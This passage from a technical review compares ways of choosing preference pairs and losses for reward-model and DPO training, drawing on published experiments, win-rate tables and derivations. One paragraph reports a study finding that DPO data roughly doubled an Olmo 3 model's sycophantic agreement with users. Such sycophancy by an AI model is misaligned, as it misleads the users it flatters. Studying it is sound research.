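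The fitted reward still puts every response in the right order, but its margins depend on the responses' percentiles and the size of the set. For a given set size and pair of percentiles, the margin is the same whether a judge scores the two responses 0.1 or 0.7 apart.

In practice, both responses usually come from the same set. The chosen response is then always truly better, so a model can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins. If the rewards are bounded, the solution approaches the simpler versions above as N grows.

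### Margins and connectivity

Wide margins help when data is scarce, because an estimate with a moderate error will still order two responses correctly if their true scores are far apart. *What Does Preference Learning Recover* tests this directly on synthetic data. The researchers made 16 items, used a small neural network to give every pair of items a true score, and trained a second network of the same design on sampled comparisons. They then repeated this with a target that had the same order but evenly spaced scores, which made the smallest margin as wide as possible. With few comparisons, the second network ordered the items much more accurately when trained on the evenly spaced target, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. The benefit was largest for the items whose original scores were closest.

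The other factor is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. Data that compares only excellent responses with terrible ones gives little help in ordering the ones in between. In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues changed how they drew the rejected responses and found that very easy and very hard ones both lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

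Changing N moves these two factors in opposite directions. The margins grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially. When N is large and the pairs join best to worst, nearly every comparison is between the very top and the very bottom of what the model can produce. The best-of-N paper tested the trade-off in two settings:

- On synthetic data, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.
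- On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, larger N again helped when pairs were few. With more pairs the smaller values caught up but did not overtake. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, which needed half as many generated responses.

On the UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best response with the worst also beat pairing the best with a random one when data was limited, and the two schemes were about equal when data was plentiful. This is evidence for best-worst pairing, even though it fails the consistency condition. However, the same reward model supplied both the training labels and the correct answers for the test, so its errors could not count against any scheme. The experiments also measured only how well a reward model orders responses, and did not train a policy on its scores.

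### How pair frequency can reverse a preference in DPO

DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry loss, with implicit scores in place of rewards. The consistency results would carry over directly if the language model could give every response any probability, but it can't, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds a compromise weighted by how often each pair appears, even with unlimited clean data.

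Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The gaps are the same as in the earlier example, so the response with reward 3 can be called A, the one with reward 2 B, and the one with reward 1 C. The policy starts out giving all three equal probability, and it has a single adjustable number, $\theta$:

$$\pi(A) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi(B) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi(C) \propto 1$$

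Raising $\theta$ makes B more probable and A less probable. Suppose that nearly all the pairs in the data compare B with C. B should win 73% of these comparisons, so training raises B's probability relative to C's. It can only do that by increasing $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of A, the best response. The trained policy now gives B a higher probability than A, and the average reward has fallen. If most of the pairs compare A with B instead, training decreases $\theta$ and A becomes the most probable response.

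The reversal requires a large imbalance. If the A–B and A–C pairs are equally common, the B–C pairs have to be about 3.6 times as common as either of them. None of the four extraction schemes would produce that imbalance from complete rankings of A, B and C, so all four would raise A with this policy. But the best response is often one the model rarely writes. If most sampled sets contain B and C without A, B–C pairs will dominate whichever scheme the developer uses.

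The proof covers the case where $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, and a policy with one parameter is much simpler than a language model. Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a correction, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench 2 prompts, each with one good and one bad response, measuring how often the model gave the good response the higher probability. AuxDPO improved on the starting model by 32% and DPO by 14%. Those figures fit the diagnosis, but the experiment did not vary the pair counts, so it cannot show how much of DPO's shortfall the counts caused.

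The judge can cause the same sensitivity even when the policy is perfectly flexible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) considers annotators who disagree. Half give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, since the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. Although each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, the mixture of the two groups does not.

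With enough data, DPO orders responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. The order therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Here the second response beats the first 50.2% of the time, but the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52.0% of the time. A larger share of third responses therefore raises the first response's Borda count relative to the second's. If the first two are equally common, raising the third's share of the data from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first above the second.

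Shirali and colleagues chose these rewards to make the contest close, and a clear favourite would be harder to displace. They also changed which answer came first in an opinion survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars, but only by shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers.

The extraction scheme partly determines how often each response is compared with each of the others. With nine ranked responses, using all pairs puts each response in eight pairs, so the alternatives it is compared with reflect what the developer sampled. Best-against-rest puts the top response in eight pairs and every other response in one. If the judge follows a single Plackett–Luce model and the policy can express that model's utilities, the choice of scheme affects only precision. Otherwise, it can also change which response the trained model prefers.

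### Whether a biased margin matters for the policy

A bias that multiplies every utility by the same factor may not matter to a developer training a language model. The best policy depends on the utilities only through their ratio to $\beta$, so multiplying them all by 1.5, which raises the log-odds between A and C from 2 to 3, has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 1.5. Developers already tune $\beta$ by trial, and this would cancel the bias.

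The best–worst bias stretches the gaps unequally, one to 1.81 and the other to 1.19, but in the three-response example its effect is close to that of lowering $\beta$ from 1 to about 0.6. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each response equal probability, the best–worst utilities lead to a policy that produces A 82% of the time, B 13% and C 4%. The true utilities with a $\beta$ of about 0.6 give 81%, 16% and 3%. Both policies have an average utility of 0.78 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model of about 0.54.

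Accurate utilities aren't sufficient for a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward on average, however many comparisons it learns from. The data barely covers some responses, and overestimating the reward for one of them is enough to make the policy pick a worse response. Their remedy deliberately biases the rewards by lowering them for poorly covered responses. Together with the gains from wide margins on small datasets, this is a reasonable argument for treating consistency as one consideration among several.

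The case is weaker when the numbers are used for more than training the policy. If a developer reads a reward model's output as the probability that one response is better, an output of 95% misleads them when the correct figure is 88%. The case is also weaker when the bias varies from prompt to prompt. If a dataset has best-of-4 pairs for some prompts and best-of-16 pairs for others, the formula above gives the same two percentiles a target margin of 1.8 on the first kind of prompt and 8.8 on the second, and no single $\beta$ corrects both. A short DPO run may stop well before its implicit scores reach such margins, which would reduce the difference. Using the same N for every prompt removes this source of variation.

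## Choosing pairs from many scored samples

The experiments that favoured best–worst pairs at large N measured reward models. When researchers instead train a language model with DPO, drawing more samples and keeping only the best and worst can produce a worse model.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they fine-tuned themselves and one its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The team kept one pair per prompt, trained the models with DPO, and tested them on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate, the share of questions on which a model judge prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline's, corrected for answer length.

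The table gives the results of best–worst pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8%. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the average distance of the best and worst scores from the mean, in standard deviations, if scores follow a normal distribution.

| Samples per prompt | Win rate with best–worst pairs | Distance of the extremes from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 0.56 |
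| 5 | 45.2% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 1.87 |
| 60 | 43.0% | 2.32 |
| 200 | 43.1% | 2.75 |
| 400 | 42.0% | 2.97 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five samples, and somewhere between 20 and 60, adding more starts to hurt performance. The other three models did not improve steadily either. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct's performance rose slightly and then fell.

### Seven positions and 21 pairings

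To find out which pairs work better, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones with scores closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

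Pairing μ+2σ with μ−2σ did best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with this pairing, about 3 points above best–worst pairs from five samples and 5 points above best–worst pairs from the same 200 samples. Pairing two good responses, μ+2σ and μ+σ, gave only 34.63%. No pairing lowered a model's score below its starting point.

The team repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

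| Rejected response | Win rate, highest response chosen | Win rate, μ+2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ−2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ−σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ+σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ+2σ | 28.4% | – |

The table supports a looser rule than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that a rejected response at μ−2σ is crucial. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, a rejected response anywhere from μ−2σ up to the mean gives nearly the same result. A win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so small differences may be noise. Results are clearly worse when the rejected response is the very lowest-scoring one or is nearly as good as the chosen one. Among 200 normally distributed scores, only four or five lie below μ−2σ, so the recommended rule amounts to skipping the bottom few.

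Using the response closest to μ−3σ or μ−4σ did about as badly as using the minimum (44.1% and 43.6%, against 43.1%). The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average only 2.75σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ−4σ is almost always the lowest one, and the experiment mostly repeats the best–worst scheme.

It is less clear why using the lowest-scored response hurts performance. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since best–worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but not the best model. They also argue mathematically that the reward gap grows with the number of samples until the loss saturates and little learning signal remains. But this argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't use them, so it applies only if the policy's implicit scores come to resemble the reward model's.

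A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 answers is often bad in an obvious way, such as stopping mid-sentence or using the wrong language. The model can then reduce the loss by avoiding a failure it almost never produces.

### Best of n against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues turned their result into a rule for any number of samples, n. The chosen response is the best of all n, and the rejected response is the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for μ−2σ.

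The lowest of five scores is not a close approximation to μ−2σ. If the scores are normally distributed, it averages μ−1.16σ and falls below μ−2σ for only 11% of prompts. The average would reach μ−2σ with about 27 samples. Rejecting the lowest-scored of five responses can still work, because μ−1.16σ is well inside the range where the choice of rejected response made little difference. As the number of samples per prompt grew from 5 to 200, the win rate rose for all four models, except for a small drop between 100 and 200 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a different reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off.

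The size of the gain is uncertain because two implementations of the same scheme differ by as much as the 3-point improvement. Meng and colleagues reported 48.2% for DPO on best–worst pairs from five samples, while Xiao's run of that scheme gave 45.2%. In the paper's comparison with this earlier work, the new method scores 49.1% with 400 samples, but that result matches the run that paired the highest-scoring response with one at μ−2σ, not with the worst of five.

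### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

In the worst-of-five rule, only the chosen response improves as n grows. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt, mostly written by people or other models, and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They fixed one side of the pair, varied the other, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning. Each figure is an average of three runs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

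| Chosen, rejected | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 | GSM8K, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, worst | 36.5% | 20.9% | 80.4% |
| Best, low | 34.5% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| Best, medium | 34.2% | 19.3% | 80.2% |
| Best, high | 33.6% | 19.6% | 79.0% |
| High, worst | 30.9% | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| Medium, worst | 26.7% | 17.0% | 78.6% |
| Low, worst | 25.8% | 15.2% | 79.3% |

The model started at 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 3 points.

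Pairs with better chosen responses usually also have a wider reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. With the chosen responses kept the same, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. With the gap held near 3.5, raising the average reward of the chosen responses by 2.2 points raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%.

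They explain the asymmetry with the policy version of the earlier result for independently drawn pairs. With $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of text that hardly ever appear among the chosen ones, they lead to nearly the same policy, because the ratio is close to zero for that text in either case. The formula doesn't strictly apply to best–worst pairs, but it suggests why making a bad response worse adds little.

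These results seem to conflict with Xiao's, where pairing the highest-scoring response with the one at μ+2σ gave only 28.4%. In Pan's data, pairing the best response with the next best gave 33.6%, nearly as good as any other pairing. The results probably differ because the responses came from different sources. Pan's model could learn by imitating better writers, whatever the rejected response was. In Xiao's experiment, the model itself generated both responses, so it learned mostly from the difference between them.

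One of Pan's tests supports this reading. Training only by imitation on the best responses reached 35.8% on UltraFeedback, while DPO with those responses as chosen and the model's current outputs as rejected reached 37.6%. The balance may differ for a developer who uses only the model's own samples. Pan and colleagues also found that making a tenth of the data on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained, raised one dataset's win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change of rejected response achieved.

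### Pairs that differ in little besides quality

A large score gap often comes with many other differences, in length, layout or tone, and the model may learn those too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure how much of the difference between two responses is a difference in quality:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps very large gaps from dominating.

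In the running example, suppose W and Z have an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 50, while W and Y have 250 and 30. The measure is 0.00037 for W–Z and 0.00052 for W–Y, so W–Y ranks higher despite its smaller gap. If W and X are nearly the same text, with an edit distance of 20 and a log-probability difference of 5, their gap of 0.1 gives 0.00096, which ranks W–X above both. Choosing W–X is good if the two responses are proofs and X has one wrong step, but bad if the 0.1 gap is noise.

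Huang and Goyal's selection method, best-of-N², computes the measure for every possible pair and keeps the pair with the highest value. They tested it on UltraFeedback prompts with five samples each. For LLaMA-3.2-1B trained on its own samples, the selected pairs had 15% smaller score gaps than best–worst pairs, 18% smaller edit distances and 47% smaller log-probability differences. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For LLaMA-2-7B, also trained on its own samples, the win rate stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's samples were already similar.

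The largest gain was from 20.0% to 24.5%, when the two responses in each pair came from different models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Goyal acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the baseline had one response from each model and the new method had several to choose from.

The score gap is the most important part of the measure. Without it, the method picks the two most similar responses, which lowered LLaMA-2-7B's win rate to 14.8%. Removing the edit distance raised that model's win rate to 24.0% but lowered its score on another benchmark, so the evidence for this exact formula is weak. Across many datasets, the measure correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone.

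### One pair or several from each prompt

The experiments described so far keep one pair per prompt. In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared training on one pair with training on several, using UltraFeedback's four scored responses per prompt. Their loss has no reference model or β. It scores a response by $q$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1.

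For a single pair, they set the best response against one of the other three at random, with loss $-\log\sigma(q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{other}})$. For several pairs, they tried adding up the separate losses and also merging all the differences inside one logistic function. For best-against-rest, the two versions are

$$-\sum_{i \in \{X,Y,Z\}} \log\sigma(q_W - q_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma(3q_W - q_X - q_Y - q_Z)$$

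For all six pairs, the merged difference is $3q_W + q_X - q_Y - 3q_Z$. These coefficients are the first-step pushes from the earlier table. The merged loss multiplies all of them by a single factor, so their proportions stay the same throughout training. In the separate version, the pairs that the model already orders well lose weight, while the others keep theirs.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In MT-Bench, a judge rates answers to 80 tasks on a scale of 1 to 10. Arena-Hard measures the model's win rate on 500 technical questions.

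| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.62 | 3.3% |
| DPO | 5.93 | 15.9% |
| Best against one other | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Best-against-rest, separate | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| Best-against-rest, merged | 6.16 | 21.6% |
| All pairs, separate | 5.72 | 14.6% |
| All pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8% |

They conclude that it is best to treat one response as good and push all the others down together, but the table doesn't support a general preference for this best-against-rest approach. On Arena-Hard, it beats using all pairs when the differences are merged but loses when they are separate.

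The losses themselves also seem unlikely to cause such large differences. When the four values of $q$ are equal, the separate and merged versions of best-against-rest have the same gradient. When W leads each of the others by 0.1, the merged gradient is only about 10% smaller. Yet one version scores 5.1% on Arena-Hard and the other 21.6%. Something else about the runs, such as the learning rate or answer length, may account for much of this gap. Compared with the single-pair loss, merging also multiplies the average difference by three, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 3.

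### Choosing a pair before the judge has scored it

Best–worst selection needs a score for every response, which takes a lot of labor or compute when the judge is a person or a large model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scores instead and sends only two responses per prompt to the judge. For each prompt, 30 open models each write a response. A group of small networks predicts each response's score, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. After each batch of prompts, the networks train on the judge's new verdicts.

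The team proposes two ways to use these predictions. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. Suppose responses W, X, Y and Z have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.05 for all of them except Y, where it is 0.3. Y could be as low as 0 and Z only as low as 0.15, so DeltaUCB sends W and Y to the judge. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest.

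The researchers built a dataset with each selection method. They used each dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a reward model. The first column of gains shows the average over four benchmarks, in percentage points. The next column leaves out AlpacaEval 2 and was calculated for this report from the researchers' results.

| Selection method | Responses judged per prompt | Average gain | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model gain |
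|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four, random other | 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Best–worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen over small Qwen | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |

Best–worst pairs do well here even with 30 candidates, which doesn't contradict the results of Xiao and colleagues. The lowest of 30 normally distributed scores averages μ−2.04σ, almost exactly where Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response. The 30 responses also come from models of very different strength, so the worst one is more likely to be an ordinary answer from a weak model than a strange answer from a good one.

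The methods that did worst were designed to find good responses or reduce uncertainty. Double Thompson Sampling, for example, tends to pick two strong answers, and it gained only 2.3 points on average. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random pairs. This reduces the amount of judging, but all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

### What open recipes do

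Melikidze and colleagues say that Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, both from the Allen Institute for AI, used UltraFeedback-style data, with pairs chosen using a judge's scores.

For Olmo 3, the institute turned to delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. The idea is that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. A large model writes the chosen response and a small model from the same family writes the rejected one, so the method needs no judge.

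The *Olmo 3* (2025) report gives a reason for this choice. Further fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3-32B made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse, apparently because the model had little left to learn by imitation. The same responses became useful once the developers paired them with much worse ones. In Pan's experiment, however, imitation alone gave almost all of the benefit, perhaps because the model's own responses were initially far worse than the ones it was copying.

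Labelling pairs by which model wrote each response works badly when the two models are close in quality. Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on the same pairs of responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, labelled in two ways. When a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time, LLaMA's win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's response was always the chosen one, the win rate fell to 10.3%.

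When the same two models write every pair, the trained model also learns whatever else separates their responses. Melikidze and colleagues found that their Qwen pairs worked well with DPO but much less well with two other training losses, and produced a poor reward model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed on the prompts used for Olmo 2 1B, as did pairs from other fixed combinations of models.

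The choice of pairs can also have side effects on behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's DPO data as 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled after DPO. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

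Other developers rely on detailed scoring. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, train a model that answers questions about images. They write a separate checklist for each question, with essential and additional criteria, and a judge gives no, half or full credit for each one. From 32 samples per question, they select pairs by five rules:

- The chosen response must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one half credit, and must not loop or mix languages.
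- The rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or get half credit on at least two.
- The total scores must differ by at least a set minimum.
- Of the pairs that remain, the four with the largest gaps go into the dataset.
- No response may appear in more than two pairs.

The full method scored 61.0 on the team's own benchmark, against 59.5 for the starting model. Dropping the requirements on essential criteria lowered the score to 58.4, and dropping the limit on reuse lowered it to 59.3. Choosing pairs at random from those above the minimum gap barely lowered the score (60.8), and choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps lowered it by about a point. Once both responses had met their own requirements, a wider gap helped little, which is similar to what Pan and colleagues found.

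### What else changes with the pairing scheme

Schemes that keep more pairs per prompt also train for more steps. With 60,000 prompts, four responses each and 128 pairs per batch, one pass takes about 470 steps for one pair per prompt and about 2,800 for all six. If training on all six pairs gives better results, the extra steps could be the reason, and if it gives worse results, the model may have overfitted. Xiao's 21 pairings avoid this problem because each has one pair per prompt. Strict rules such as Yu's can also change which prompts are used, since a prompt with no valid pair drops out. A fair test would compare schemes on the same set of prompts, once after equal numbers of prompts and once after equal numbers of training steps.

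The best β probably also differs between schemes, since best–worst pairs had an effect similar to that of a lower β in the earlier three-response example. Xiao and colleagues used one value per model for every pairing, 0.01 for three of the models and 0.1 for the other. Yu and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for their data. Some of the decline Xiao and colleagues saw with best–worst pairs may therefore come from using a β that suited five samples but not 400.

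The scorer that selects the pairs may also share biases with the judge that tests the result. If both favour confident answers with many headings, a scheme that selects more strongly for high scores will look better without being more useful. Length control corrects for only one such bias. In Pan's UltraFeedback results, improving the chosen response from low to best added almost 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about 1 point on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong. These results support improving the chosen response only for the kind of quality that a model judge rewards, though they don't prove bias, since chat data may do little for mathematics.

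Finally, the most extreme scores may be the scorer's mistakes. This makes the lowest-scoring response a bad choice only if errors are concentrated at the extremes, for example because the reward model gives a very low score to a correct answer in an unusual format. Ordinary noise is not enough. If true quality and random error contribute equally to the variance of normally distributed scores, a response that scores 3σ below the mean is on average 1.5σ below it in true quality, and is still the one most likely to be worst. Developers can check for concentrated errors by rescoring the few highest and lowest responses with a different reward model, or by reading some of them.

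## Losses that use the whole ranking at once

The schemes described so far break a ranking into pairs and compute a separate loss for each pair. A listwise loss is a single loss for the whole ranking, computed from the implicit scores of all the responses to a prompt. Most of these losses come from learning to rank, the study of how to train search engines to rank documents.

### DPO under the Plackett–Luce model

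Rafailov and colleagues derived a listwise version of DPO in an appendix. It starts from the Plackett–Luce model with rewards as utilities, so the judge picks W first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_W}}{e^{r_W}+e^{r_X}+e^{r_Y}+e^{r_Z}}$$

As in ordinary DPO, each reward equals the response's implicit score plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If $C$ is the exponential of that term, then $e^{r} = C e^{s}$ for every response, and $C$ cancels:

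$$\frac{C e^{s_W}}{C e^{s_W}+C e^{s_X}+C e^{s_Y}+C e^{s_Z}} = \frac{e^{s_W}}{e^{s_W}+e^{s_X}+e^{s_Y}+e^{s_Z}}$$

The same cancellation happens when the judge picks X from the remaining three and Y from the remaining two. Multiplying these probabilities and taking the negative log gives the loss for a ranking of $K$ responses, numbered from best to worst:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

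For two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Each pick pushes the picked response up by one minus its current probability of being picked. It pushes every other remaining response down by that response's own probability. At the first training step all the scores are zero, so the remaining responses are equally likely:

| Pick | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W from four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
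| X from three | | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Y from two | | | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

On this scale, a single DPO pair pushes each of its responses by 0.5, so all six pairs together would push the four responses, from best to worst, by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These pushes are symmetrical, but the Plackett–Luce loss pushes Z hardest because Z is a candidate in all three picks and is never chosen. With nine responses, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the best by +0.89, the worst by −1.83 and the sixth by almost nothing.

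This loss pushes down mainly on the lowest-ranked response, which could be a drawback when that response is an unusual failure. Xiao and colleagues got worse results when they used the lowest of many samples as the rejected response.

### Whether pairs discard transitivity

Papers on listwise losses often argue that breaking a ranking into pairs loses information. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that it discards the structure of the original ranking, and *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument against all pairwise methods. The case for a method called GraphDPO includes the stronger claim that pairs lose transitivity, the rule that if W beats X and X beats Y, then W beats Y.

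If the ranking is a total order and the developer uses all the pairs, no information is lost, because only one ranking of the four responses agrees with all six pairs. The model can't learn a cycle from them, because it has a single implicit score for each response and numerical order is transitive. The three adjacent pairs alone determine the whole ranking. The best–worst and best-against-rest schemes lose information only because they leave out comparisons that the pairs they keep don't imply.

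The Plackett–Luce loss changes how much each comparison counts and how the comparisons affect one another. At the first step, it gives exactly the same pushes as training on all pairs with a weight of 1/2 on the three pairs that W wins, 2/3 on the two that X wins and 1 on the pair of Y and Z. In general, a pair whose winner was picked from $m$ responses gets a weight of $2/m$. The consistency condition also groups pairs by winner, and it allows a different weight for each group.

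The comparisons start to affect one another once the scores move apart. Suppose Z's implicit score has risen to 2 while the other three are still at zero. The pushes from W's comparisons with the rest are then:

| Loss | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | +1.88 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| One pick from four | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.71 |

X and Y together receive over half of the downward push with separate pairs, even though the model misjudges Z the most, but only about a fifth with a single pick. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes down hardest on whichever lower-ranked response the model currently scores highest, so it pushes a good response like X down less as long as the model scores a worse one higher.

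That property is sensible, but statistical theory gives no reason to expect a large benefit from it. In the earlier three-response example, fitting to all pairs took only about 5% more rankings than the Plackett–Luce fit to reach the same precision.

### Per-token scores and sets of responses

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which Song and colleagues published in 2024, uses the same series of picks, each setting one response against all those below it. The difference is in the scores. PRO has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $p$, as RRHF does:

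$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{p_j}}$$

PRO also adds a fine-tuning term for the best response. Its ranking loss has the same formula as Plackett–Luce DPO, and Liu and colleagues treat the two as the same loss, but the numbers that go into the formula are different. A lead of 2 in PRO means that the better response's tokens are on average $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the worse one's. In the earlier DPO example, the same lead required a change of only about 5% per token. PRO's leads therefore tend to stay small, and its pushes fade much more slowly during training.

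Multi-Preference Optimization replaces the ranking with two sets, one of good responses and one of bad ones. In the running example, W and X score above the average of 0.55 and form the good set, while Y and Z form the bad one. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{w_W e^{s_W} + w_X e^{s_X}}{w_W e^{s_W} + w_X e^{s_X} + w_Y e^{s_Y} + w_Z e^{s_Z}}$$

where a response's weight $w$ grows with the distance of its score from the average. With one response in each set and equal weights, this is again the DPO loss. If all the weights are equal, the first step pushes W and X up by 0.25 each and Y and Z down by 0.25 each. If the outliers W and Z have twice the weight of the other two, the pushes are +0.33, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.33.

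This loss doesn't compare W with X, so it avoids pushing down a good response for being second best. However, the loss depends on the combined weight of the good set, so training can lower it by raising only W or only X. Once W is ahead of X, W gets a larger share of the upward push, and its lead tends to grow.

### LiPO-λ: weighting pairs by their effect on a ranking metric

LiPO-λ keeps all six pairs but makes each pair's weight depend on where the model currently ranks its two responses. *LiPO*, which appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025, takes these weights from a learning-to-rank method called LambdaLoss:

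$$L = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

The gain $G_i$ is $2^{\psi_i} - 1$, where $\psi_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$. The discount $D_i$ is the logarithm of one plus the response's position in the list when sorted by the model's implicit scores. The sum of $G_i/D_i$ over all responses is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results that rewards placing good items near the top. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much DCG would change if responses $i$ and $j$ swapped places.

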